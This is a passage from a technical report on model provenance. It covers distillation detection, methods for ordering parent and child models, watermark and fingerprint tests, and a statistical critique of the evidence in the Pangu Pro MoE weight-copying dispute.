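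The result no longer holds if the two models have separate initialisations, because the gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between the networks. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They trained a student on images of random noise to match only extra outputs of the teacher that played no part in classification. The student learned to recognise more than half of real digits, but only if it started from the teacher's initial weights.

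These results are of limited use for attribution. A teacher and student that share a base are siblings or parent and child, so a weight test will relate them whether or not one learned from the other. The calculation suggests a further clue, that the student's update should point partly in the same direction as the teacher's. But fine-tunes on similar data can also have correlated updates, as two of Monarch-7B's parents did, and the calculation covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands.

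The trait is poor evidence, since a model's outputs can show a preference for owls for many reasons. Successful transfer through unrelated data suggests a shared initialisation, but failure to transfer doesn't prove separate ones. A tester who can fine-tune the suspect model usually has its weights and can compare them directly. The exception is a closed model that its developer lets customers fine-tune.

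### Comparing answers

If the student shares no weights with its teacher, the tester has to look at behaviour or records. The simplest behavioural test counts how often two models give the same answer. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a version that needs only the ability to send prompts.

The tester picks *T* short random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess, because nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. For each prompt, the tester compares only the first token of the two models' answers. The similarity μ is the share of prompts for which these tokens match.

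No fixed value of μ indicates a relation, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models. The tester concludes that the suspect derives from the candidate parent only if it agrees significantly more often with the candidate than with any of the controls. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. If the two rates are treated as coming from independent samples, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.01.

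Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. It found 80–90% of the related pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were related. The derived models were customised versions of existing ones, so the figures don't measure how well the method detects students trained from scratch.

The p-value can also show that the suspect agrees with the candidate more than with these particular controls, but not why. If the suspect and the candidate learned from similar data and the controls did not, the test could wrongly indicate that the suspect was derived from the candidate. Sending more prompts would not correct this error and would make the false result look more certain.

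Independently trained models can make very similar predictions. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models independently on the same data. At all four checkpoints, the two models' next-word predictions diverged less from each other than Llama 2's did from those of its descendants Vicuna and Code Llama. Models that have barely begun training may agree simply because they all predict common words, but the result still held after 18 billion tokens.

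*Stemma* (2026) describes a test for someone who controls the source model. The tester uses that model's next-token scores to build a fingerprint and needs only text answers from the suspect model. The method assumes that nobody has set up the suspect model to detect or filter the test prompts, which may not be true in a dispute.

### Comparing activations

REEF and similar methods run the same text through both models and compare the activations using CKA. Since CKA ignores the order of the units, it could in principle detect a student that has learned to represent text as its teacher does.

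The published numbers, including REEF's detection rates on the two benchmarks described earlier, are mostly for a different task, separating descendants from everything else. Thakur and Khoury tested two general methods of comparing activations and IPGuard, which uses inputs near a model's decision boundaries. Both of their benchmarks counted distilled students as unrelated.

| Method | Very small networks: AUC | GPT-2-style models: AUC |
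| --- | --- | --- |
| SVCCA (activations) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CKA (activations) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| IPGuard (decision boundaries) | 0.70 | 0.91 |

SVCCA's near-perfect results show that students and independent models nearly always scored below true descendants. They don't show whether students scored above independent models, which matters when looking for a model's teacher. The GPT-2-style benchmark contains only three students, too few to answer that.

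FuseLLM-7B is a more suggestive case. Its developers trained Llama 2 on the combined predictions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT 7B, so its high AttnDiff scores with OpenLLaMA and MPT could be a trace of the two extra teachers. But AttnDiff may also give high scores to models that learned from similar text. A tester should therefore check how Llama 2 itself scores against those two models. REEF needs the same kind of control because it can also give unrelated models high scores.

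### Tests designed for distillation

In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) test whether a suspect model was distilled from a particular teacher. The tester trains "shadow models" for comparison, some on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. The tester then measures how well the suspect and each shadow model predict the teacher's reasoning, and converts the suspect's score into a p-value.

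With Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the suspects' base model, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. But the shadow models that formed the null distribution had never trained on any teacher's reasoning. A suspect trained on a different teacher's reasoning might also predict Qwen's unusually well, because such texts tend to have a similar style. A fairer null distribution would include students of other teachers.

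*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) builds on membership inference, a way of estimating whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text they trained on better than new text, so the method checks how well the suspect model predicts text generated by the suspected teacher. The main danger is that some text is easy for every model to predict, so the tester needs to know how well other models predict it. The suspect's training data may also have included the teacher's answers from public web pages, even if its developer never queried the teacher.

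*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for the training examples instead of the teacher. A distilled model should answer more confidently on questions it trained on, so the method measures how far the probabilities of the tokens it generates fall below a high reference value. The method beat existing ones at finding distillation data but was weaker on pretraining data. A match can show that a question was in the training set, but it doesn't identify the teacher, because two developers could have used the same public questions with different teachers.

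*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. Without the teacher's weights, the method can't compare the two models' weights directly. A positive result would be evidence that the student was trained to imitate the teacher, not that its weights were derived from the teacher's.

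### Watermarks and planted patterns

A provider can watermark its model's text in advance to make it easier to trace. One common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes the model choose tokens from one list slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text may also come to favour that list. If 50% of tokens in ordinary text are on the favoured list but 52% are in a 10,000-token sample from the student, the student's share is four standard deviations above chance, assuming the tokens are independent.

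The watermark's list of favoured tokens usually depends on the last few tokens, so the student has to learn a different bias for each context, which makes the signal much weaker. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested detection on 1,200 students with 24 different architectures, all trained on text from the same watermarked teacher. In one setting, with a watermark window of three tokens, the paper's new method detected 45% of the students at *p* ≤ 0.001, while an existing method detected 1.3%.

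At the looser threshold of *p* ≤ 0.05, the new method detected 96–100% of students for each of several teachers, but up to one in 20 models that were not distilled from the teacher could also test positive. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier research in which a learned watermark did not survive further fine-tuning well, so a student's developer may be able to weaken the signal this way.

A provider can also train the teacher to answer in a distinctive way. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, fine-tuned models to end their answers to maths questions with sentences that follow a private set of meaning patterns. Each pattern sets how a sentence relates its ideas, but the wording can vary. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new maths questions and counts the answers that follow one of the patterns.

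Some answers will fit by accident. Tests on models without the fingerprint put the accidental rate at no more than 2.95%. For a false-positive rate of at most one in a thousand, the threshold is

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which Sun and colleagues round up to 22. They then trained students on 1,000 of the fingerprinted model's answers and varied the share that came from maths questions. With only 50 maths answers among the 1,000, the student followed the patterns in 57 of 100 test answers. With larger shares the count settled at around 90. Five other planted fingerprints, including one based on a watermark, failed in every version of the experiment.

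The new fingerprint failed too when the training set contained no maths answers, so a developer who avoided training on answers in the chosen subject would escape detection. The fingerprint also survives ordinary fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, so a positive result doesn't show whether the suspect was distilled from the model or is a modified copy of it. The owner can distinguish the two by comparing weights, if they can obtain the suspect's.

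A positive result on any test in this group can have the same innocent explanation. People publish AI-generated text and other developers collect it from the web, so a suspect model could pick up a watermark or a planted habit without its developer having used the teacher. This risk grows with the amount of marked text in circulation. For the same reason, outputs that identify a model as another company's are weak evidence of distillation.

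### Developers' records

The most direct evidence of distillation is often in files outside the model. The student's developer may have kept the training data, the training settings and the starting checkpoint. The teacher's provider may have logs of each customer's prompts and the teacher's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* notes that major AI providers have deployed systems to detect distillation.

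Logs can also produce false positives, because a company may send a model millions of prompts to test a product or compare competitors. The logs can show that somebody collected the answers, but not that anybody trained a model on them. The evidence for distillation is much stronger if the same answers appear in the student's training data. Records can be incomplete or false, and outsiders rarely see them without the developer's cooperation or a court order.

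DeepSeek's documentation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lists R1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the base. Anyone with the weights of the distilled model and the Qwen base can check the claim about Qwen in minutes, but the best evidence available for the claim about R1 is DeepSeek's own account.

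## Telling parent from child

Most tests of relatedness, including weight cosine and distance, give the same score when the two models are swapped, so they can't show whether model B came from A, A came from B, or both came from a third model. Finding the direction requires other evidence, such as a feature of the weights that training changes in a predictable way, another model from the same family, or the developers' records. Several methods get the direction right most of the time in their own experiments, but each relies on assumptions about the family's history, and a wrong assumption can reverse the answer.

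### Three histories that look alike

Even row matching is symmetric. If row 3 of A pairs with row 8 of B, they still pair when A and B are swapped, so Spearman's correlation doesn't change.

Suppose three models have two weights each: A = (13, 10), B = (10, 14) and C = (10, 10). Someone who has only A and B could explain their relationship in three ways.

| History | Updates | Distance between A and B |
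| --- | --- | --- |
| A → B | (−3, 4) | 5 |
| B → A | (3, −4) | 5 |
| A ← C → B | (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 5 |

Even with C, the distances do not show which model is the parent. C is 3 away from A and 4 away from B, so the shortest links join A to C and C to B. The same three distances fit three histories equally well: a parent C with children A and B, the chain A → C → B, and the chain B → C → A.

In general, once a tester links the models of a family into a tree, any of them could be the root, and choosing the root fixes the direction of every link. If reliable documents identify the base model, they solve most of the problem of telling parent from child.

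### MoTHer: distances plus kurtosis

MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, gets the links from weight distances and the direction from kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For weights *w* with mean μ, it is

E[(*w* − μ)⁴] / (E[(*w* − μ)²])²,

where E means the average. Four weights of 1 and four of −1 have a kurtosis of 1. The weights 2, −2 and six zeros have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4.

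The study found that kurtosis generally rises during broad pretraining and falls during fine-tuning on a narrower task. A fine-tune should therefore have a lower kurtosis than its parent. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models in each layer, and average over the layers. (For LoRA, use the rank of the difference instead.)
2. Group the models into families, since unrelated models are much further apart.
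3. Add up the kurtosis of each model's layers.
4. Give every possible arrow from one model to another a cost equal to the distance between them. If the kurtosis suggests the opposite direction, add a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance.
5. Choose one parent for every model except the root, without creating loops, so that the total cost is as low as possible. A standard algorithm, Chu–Liu/Edmonds, finds the answer.

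In tests on sets of 105 vision models, each made up of five families, MoTHer got 94% of the links right, including their direction, when the models came from full fine-tuning, and 96–100% when they came from LoRA. In a larger family with 121 models and five levels, it got 79% right.

The tester also has to know what kind of training took place. Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 are versions of an image generator that continued broad training. The kurtosis rule would have favoured the wrong directions for them, so the experimenters reversed it. MoTHer then made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 instead of its sibling. Horwitz and colleagues later used upload times to determine direction, because kurtosis and similar cues often failed to generalise.

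### Witness Overlap: comparing updates with a third model

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The weight changes that lead from a parent to two of its children are therefore nearly at right angles. The changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child point in partly the same direction, because both undo the first child's own update.

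To find which of two models is the parent of the other:

1. Pick a third model from the same family, the witness.
2. Subtract the first model's weights from the second's and from the witness's, one matrix at a time. Leave out the embeddings, the output matrix and the scaling factors.
3. Compute the cosine between the two differences for each matrix, and average the results.
4. Repeat the calculation with the second model as the starting point.
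5. Whichever starting point gives the lower score is the parent.

Suppose the tester compares C with A in the example above and uses B as the witness. The directions from C to A and B are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which have a cosine of 0. The directions from A to C and B are (−3, 0) and (−3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.6. Therefore, by this test, C is the parent of A.

More generally, let ρ be the cosine between the child's update and the witness's, and let the child's update be λ times as long. The score from the parent is ρ, and the score from the child is

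(λ − ρ)/√(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

The child's score is higher exactly when ρ < λ/2. The test therefore fails if the two updates are too similar or the child has changed very little compared with the witness.

Both problems seem uncommon. In 16 families containing 176 language models, the median ρ was 0.0006 and the median λ was 1. With one witness per decision, the test got the direction right 95.3% of the time. On the same models, MoTHer's kurtosis rule was right 74.4% of the time, and a rule that picks the model with the smaller weights was right 76.9% of the time. Averaging over all available witnesses raised Witness Overlap's accuracy to 99.4%.

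The failures fit the formula. Three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 0.5B had nearly identical updates, so none was a useful witness for the others. One fine-tune of SmolLM2 135M had changed so little that a witness's update was almost 100,000 times as long as its own.

Telling siblings from a parent and child is harder. If A, B and the witness are all children of a missing model, and their updates are equal in size and at right angles to each other, the scores from A and B are both 0.5. A tester can therefore treat two high scores as a sign of siblings, but has to choose the threshold using other families. Li and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, which is the average of the accuracies for sibling pairs and parent-child pairs.

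The 95.3% also comes mostly from families in which each model is a direct child of the base. Witness Overlap works well there because it effectively locates the point where the paths between models meet. In the chain A → C → B, that point is C, and the weights could be the same as in the example. The test would again identify C as the parent of A, although A is now the parent of C. A witness that descends from the child can thus reverse the result. The tester needs a witness that branched off from the parent separately, but can't confirm from the three sets of weights that it did.

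### Ordering a chain

If the tester knows the base, a variation of this test can put a chain of fine-tunes in order. Suppose a developer trains M1 from the base, M2 from M1 and M3 from M2. Suppose also that the updates *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

For each fine-tune, the tester compares the direction to the base with the direction to each other fine-tune. The direction from M2 to the base is −(*u*₁ + *u*₂) and the direction from M2 to M1 is −*u*₂, so the cosine between them is 1/√2, or 0.71. The direction from M2 to M3 is *u*₃, so its cosine with the direction to the base is 0.

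| Starting point | Cosine for M1 | Cosine for M2 | Cosine for M3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2 | 0.71 | – | 0 | 0.35 |
| M3 | 0.82 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |

The average rises along the chain because a later model's path back to the base overlaps with its paths to the earlier fine-tunes. Li and colleagues made five chains by training base models on exam questions, then conversations, then medical questions. The averages gave the correct order in all five, which is encouraging, but five chains with the same three stages are a small sample.

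The method works only if the tester knows which model is the base. If the tester mistook M3 for the base, the method would put the models in reverse order. It also assumes that the models form a chain, and would sort three siblings by the size of their updates. The tester can check for a chain by seeing whether the supposed first fine-tune scores close to zero, as it should. Three siblings with equal updates at right angles would all average 0.71.

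### Fine-tuning path inference: changes in likelihood

Outsiders can't compare weights when a developer offers a model only through an API. For such cases, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, compare how well each model predicts examples of particular tasks. Their method needs an API that returns the probability of each token in a supplied text. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to the training examples, and models later derived from it should inherit some of that increase.

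Suppose fine-tuning a base model on maths produces P, and fine-tuning P on translation produces K. The table shows the average log-probability per token, with numbers closer to zero meaning better prediction.

| Model | Maths | Translation | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| P | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| K | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

From a parent to its child, only one task should improve. From a grandparent, two or more should. From a descendant back to its ancestor, at least one should get worse. For a candidate parent *f* and a model *m*, the score is therefore

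*s*(*f* → *m*) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|),

where δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the two largest changes and δ_min is the smallest or most negative. P scores 0.8 as the parent of K, while the base scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Reversing the true direction, K scores −0.8 as the parent of P. The same tree algorithm that MoTHer uses then picks the set of arrows with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 families of seven or nine models each. Using 100 of the actual training examples per task, the method found the right parent for 74% of the models. With new examples of the same tasks, it found the right parent for only 56%, while simply assuming that every model came directly from the base was right for 32%. The method correctly detected traces of an ancestor's training 92% of the time with the actual training examples, but 46% of the time with new ones.

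The method requires a complete list of the tasks and a family with no missing models or merges. The main results also assume a known base model. The method adds little for someone who has the weights, because weight distances recovered every link in these families, and the known base then determines which model in each link is the parent.

### Knowledge-evolution attestation

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (USENIX Security 2026), Shang, Li and colleagues test a specific claim of parentage by checking whether the change in a model's weights accounts for the change in its behaviour.

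1. Take the claimed parent's weights θ_P, the child's weights θ_C, and θ₀, the weights from which the parent began training. Build an "evolution model" with the weights θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.
2. Run all three models on the same test inputs, taken from the parent's training data where possible.
3. Use a trained encoder to turn each model's responses into a vector.
4. Combine the child's vector with the evolution model's, using a small trained network, and compute the cosine between the result and the parent's vector.

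The weights of the child and the evolution model add up to the parent's weights plus its starting weights, θ_P + θ₀. What the child kept and what fine-tuning changed should together match what the parent had learned. The check is asymmetric because it uses the claimed parent's starting weights and test inputs.

In families of small image classifiers, scores clustered at 0.83–0.88 for true parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents, and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. In the Llama 3 family, the scores separated true parents from other models with an AUC of 0.977. However, for that family Shang and colleagues used siblings in place of grandparents, and the published Llama 3.1 8B weights in place of the true starting weights.

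The encoder learned from labelled examples to score true parents high and other models low, so the score gaps may not carry over to very different model families. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, consistency is a necessary condition for descent, so failing the check counts against a claim of parentage, but passing doesn't prove it. They get a stronger result only by assuming that the difference between unrelated models can't behave like a training update. The claimant must also be unable to forge θ₀ or the test inputs, which Shang and colleagues assume a trusted party holds.

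### When quantisation, merging or a missing model upsets the order

A quantised copy and its original are almost equally far from every other model, so distances hardly show which of the two is the parent of a third model. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantised models on Hugging Face have no children, so it is reasonable to place quantised copies at the ends of the tree unless there is evidence that someone trained one further.

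Rounding can also make Witness Overlap give the wrong answer. Suppose the tester has two fine-tunes with updates of length 1, but only a quantised copy of their parent. If the rounding error has length *r* and is at right angles to both updates, the score is *r*²/(1 + *r*²) from the quantised parent and 1/√(2(1 + *r*²)) from a child. The two are equal at *r* = 1, and with a larger error, the child scores lower and is mistaken for the parent. For example, if a 4-bit copy's rounding error is 6% of the weights' length and a light fine-tune's update is 2%, then *r* = 3, and the scores are 0.90 from the quantised parent and 0.22 from a child.

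Rounding the child has the opposite effect, because it moves the child further from the rest of the family. When Li and colleagues rounded only the child to 8 bits, accuracy with one witness rose from 94% to 99.25%. Accuracy was 97% when they rounded every model in three families.

Merging causes a different error, in which the merged model is mistaken for a parent of the models it was made from. An equal merge of A and B from the earlier example has the weights (11.5, 12). It is 2.5 away from A, B and their parent C, while C is further than that from both A and B. A tree built from the shortest links would therefore put the merge in the centre, and could make A and B its children. Witness Overlap would also mistake the merge for A's parent, whether the witness was B or C. Li and colleagues tested only whether a merge came from the base of its family, which their method got right about 96–97%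 of the time with one witness.

Fitting mixture weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir do, can help tell a merge from its parents. If the merge is half A and half B, then A is twice the merge minus B, and few people would merge models with mixture weights of 2 and −1. Because this merge has two parents, the family has to be represented as a graph in which a model can have more than one parent.

A missing intermediate model can make a grandparent look like a parent, and it can also make a descendant look like the parent of its ancestor. Suppose someone trains a chat model from a base, and two developers fine-tune the chat model separately. Both fine-tunes lie in a similar direction from the base because they share the chat model's update. If the chat model is missing and the shared update is longer than each fine-tune's own update, then by the formula above, Witness Overlap will identify one of the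 fine-tunes as the parent of the base.

Two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B from the research institute INSAIT may be an example. The cosine similarity between their updates was 0.58, and the test got the direction wrong when either served as a witness for the other. A shared, undocumented training stage could explain this, but so could similar training data.

### What dates and training records can settle

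Dates can rule out some possible parents. A model that was public in March can't descend from one whose training began in June. But the order of release isn't always the order of training, since a company can publish a fine-tune and keep its parent private for another year. An upload date may also be the date of a later copy. Even accurate dates can't distinguish a parent and child from siblings that came out at different times.

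The developer of A can also use its training records to test whether B is independent of A's training run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early on. The developer takes a sample of A's training examples, measures how well B predicts each one, and computes Spearman's correlation between those results and the examples' positions in the run. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so if B is independent of the run, any correlation is due to chance, and the test gives an exact p-value.

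Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

The same test could in principle separate the three histories if the order comes from the training run that produced A from its starting weights. If B came from A, B should show traces of that order. If A came from B, B existed before the run and can't show traces of it. If both came from C, B may show traces of C's training but not of the later run that produced A. The published experiments used long pretraining runs, and a short fine-tuning run would probably leave a weaker signal.

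The record also has to be older than the dispute, because anyone who can query B could sort texts by how well B predicts them and present the result as A's training order. A developer can guard against suspicion of doing this by depositing a cryptographic hash of the data order (a short code computed from the file) with a third party before releasing the model.

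## Reaching a verdict without a false accusation

A high similarity score supports an accusation of copying only if models with unrelated weights rarely score as high. That was hard to judge in a July 2025 dispute over Huawei's model Pangu Pro MoE, because either inherited weights or similar training can raise the statistic the dispute centered on.

### The claim about Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei's documentation describes training Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 13 trillion tokens. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had converted Alibaba's dense model Qwen2.5 14B into a mixture of experts and trained it further, rather than starting from scratch.

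Their evidence was the spread of the weights in each layer. Other researchers call the method PDF, for parameter distribution fingerprint, and it is the "Intrinsic Fingerprint" of the benchmark table earlier in this report. It works as follows:

1. Compute the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices.
2. List the results in layer order, which gives four curves for each model.
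3. If the models have different depths, stretch the shorter curves by linear interpolation.
4. Compute the correlation between each pair of corresponding curves, and average the four results.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output, an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

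The method was also checked on models derived from known bases. The curves of NVIDIA's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B and two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 7B stayed close to those of their bases. The curves of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B also stayed close to those of its base. This model is the most relevant example because Alibaba made it by the kind of conversion that Huawei was accused of using.

According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Huawei denied the claim, the repository containing the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it while the press covered the dispute. The accusers also alleged in their paper that Huawei's technical report contained fabrications and that core contributors probably knew of misconduct, neither of which a correlation between weights can show.

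The background range of 0.3 to 0.7 also makes the gap look wider than it is. Pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, so some pairs of models from a single developer came close to 0.927. It is unclear how many of those pairs share weights.

### Inherited weights or a similar recipe?

The standard deviation of a weight matrix doesn't depend on where each weight is in the matrix. For example, the lists (1, −1, 2, −2) and (2, −2, −1, 1) have the same standard deviation, but the cosine between them is 0. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, random initialisation changes the standard deviation by only about 0.02%. Two models that start from different seeds with the same settings therefore begin with almost identical curves, although their weights are unrelated.

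Training then changes the curves in ways that depend on the architecture, the data, the learning rate and the weight decay. Two developers who made similar choices could end up with similar curves even if neither used the other's weights.

The curves are also short, with only 32 points each for a 32-layer model, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so they provide much less independent evidence than one might expect from billions of weights. Any two curves that rise smoothly with depth will correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98.

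A similar recipe doesn't guarantee a high score. Some pairs of Qwen models scored only 0.4 even though one company made both. A score of 0.927 between models from two different companies needs an explanation, and inheritance is a reasonable one to test.

The best controls would be pairs of models that differ only in their random seeds. Zhu and colleagues trained such pairs for their tests, as did Zhang and Goldstein, but Yoon and colleagues' comparison included none. Pangu's score of 0.927 would be much stronger evidence if such pairs scored around 0.5, and almost worthless if they scored 0.95.

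### How high do unrelated models score?

Chen and colleagues computed PDF scores for 27 pairs of models with independent origins. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.96, and 15 of the 27 were above 0.7. Five were higher than Pangu's 0.927, including the score of 0.956 for the pair Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B.

These results seem to undermine the accusation, but they may not be comparable with the original ones. Chen and colleagues rescale the scores in their figures to run from 0 to 1. If they calculated their listed PDF scores as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation, the highest of the 27 correlations would be 0.912, just below Pangu's.

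Their Trace scores raise another doubt. Trace replaces each matrix's standard deviation with its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. These two measures are proportional for matrices of the same shape with a mean near zero, so PDF and Trace should give the same correlations for the attention matrices. The main difference is that Trace also includes the three matrices around the hidden units.

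Yet Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B score 0.93 on PDF and 0.23 on Trace. Both results can be right only if the three extra matrices have an average correlation of about −0.71. For DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B, the average would have to be −0.84. Such strong negative correlations between unrelated models seem unlikely, so the PDF code in this study probably calculates something different from the original method. The five high scores are a good reason to measure the background again with the accusers' code, but they don't refute the claim.

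### Models from the same series

Chen and colleagues designed Trace partly to detect family resemblance. They compared the 27 independent pairs with ten pairs from the same series, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B. Models of different sizes in a series usually have separate initialisations, but their developer trains them in much the same way.

| Type of pair | Average Trace score |
| --- | --- |
| Independent origins | 0.311 |
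| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.479 |
| Same series, different sizes | 0.650 |

A randomly chosen same-series pair outscored a randomly chosen independent pair on Trace 85% of the time. Trace scores therefore seem to reflect a shared recipe as well as inherited weights. Llama 2 7B and 13B are an even clearer example. They scored 0.984 on Chen and colleagues' version of PDF but only 0.012 on AWM, which compares the weights themselves after matching the residual streams.

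One of the ten pairs, Mistral 7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B, probably does share weights. Its AWM score was 0.67, while no independent pair in Zeng and colleagues' calibration scored above 0.015. Leaving this pair out lowers the same-series average only to 0.63.

The Trace scores also need rechecking. When Chen and colleagues added random noise with a stated standard deviation of 0.0001 to the weights, the score for Gemma 2B and 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the same-series average fell to 0.52. Noise that small should hardly change the size of any matrix.

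A moderate Trace score therefore does not prove copying. Very high scores are more informative, since the highest same-series score was 0.930 and the lowest score for models with a shared base was 0.997. But the shared-base models were mostly ordinary fine-tunes. A dense model converted to a mixture of experts and trained on trillions more tokens might score well below 0.997, so this gap does not provide a threshold for a case like Pangu's.

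### Spectral tests of Pangu

Two later studies compared Pangu with other models by their singular values. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, introduced GhostSpec, which multiplies each layer's query matrix by its key matrix and its value matrix by its output matrix. Rearranging the units inside these products leaves their singular values unchanged. GhostSpec rescales the largest singular values to run from 0 to 1, measures the average squared difference between the models' lists, and pairs up layers in order if the depths differ. It then converts the average difference *d* into a similarity score,

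1 − 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − τ))),

where τ is the difference at which the score is 0.5 and *k* sets how sharply it falls. A score of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that the models share 93% of anything.

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measure how quickly the largest values fall off. They take the squared singular values λ₁ to λₙ of each matrix, from smallest to largest, and compute

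α = 1 + *k* / Σ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁/λₙ₋ₖ),

where the sum covers the largest *k* values and *k* is half of *n*. For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, α is 1 + 2/(ln 4 + ln 2), or 1.96. Doubling all the weights doesn't change it. The similarity between two models is the rank correlation of α across layers, averaged over seven types of matrix. For Pangu, they first averaged the results over the experts.

| Model compared with Pangu Pro MoE | GhostSpec | Rank correlation of α |
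| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B (a fine-tune of Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The scores from these two methods are the best published evidence for the accusation. Both put the Qwen2.5 14B family far ahead of the other candidates. GhostSpec even scores Qwen2.5 14B as more similar to Pangu (0.93) than to its own coding version (0.87). The low scores for Qwen1.5 14B also suggest that Pangu resembles one generation of Qwen, not Alibaba's models in general.

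Yet both methods also give high scores to some pairs of models with unrelated weights. GhostSpec gives 0.78 to Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, which come from different companies. Zhang and colleagues' measure gives 0.92 to LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately and whose weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.01. This score is slightly higher than Pangu's with Qwen2.5 14B. The same measure scores a merged model and one of its parents as low as 0.80, so no single threshold would classify all these pairs correctly.

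The two studies also confirm the original analysis less independently than they seem to. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared entries, which determines the standard deviation of the entries when their mean is zero. PDF, Trace and both spectral methods thus summarise the magnitudes in a matrix and ignore its directions. If a similar training recipe produced similar singular values in two models, all four methods could give the same false match.

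Wang and colleagues write that confirming a connection would take further evidence. But Zhang and colleagues assume the disputed connection by describing Pangu as derived from the Qwen2.5 14B family before they present their scores. Zhang and Goldstein used MDIR to compare 25 models, including Pangu, which they listed as "of unclear origin".

A test that matches individual positions or units would distinguish the two explanations much better. Pangu's weights are public, so a tester can align its residual stream with Qwen's and compare the attention matrices layer by layer. The positions should match clearly if the weights came from Qwen, even after long retraining, but not if only the recipes were similar, since MDIR found no significant match between models trained on the same data from different seeds.

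### A procedure for testing a claim

A tester can avoid most of these problems by making the important choices before computing the suspect's score:

1. Write down the claim in terms of weights, for example that the suspect's attention matrices came from a named checkpoint.
2. Collect independent models with the same architecture as the suspect and, if possible, a similar training recipe.
3. Choose the test, the matrices to include and the threshold.
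4. Compute the suspect's score, then run at least one test of a different kind.
5. Publish the controls' scores beside the suspect's, along with the code.
6. Withhold a verdict if the tests disagree, the controls are too few or the score falls between the ranges for related and unrelated models.

The exact claim matters because tools differ in what they count as a relation between models. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit counts distillation as descent, as well as inherited weights, so anyone who cites a result from the kit should say whether it concerns inherited weights or the broader definition.

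Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores makes a method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its best result on their 55 pairs of models, and reported results on those same pairs. This treats the competing methods alike, but the error rates on new models could be higher. Choosing the suspect after seeing the scores can cause the same problem. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and one pair will have the highest score even if no models are related, so accusing a suspect picked for its high score requires stronger evidence than accusing one named in advance.

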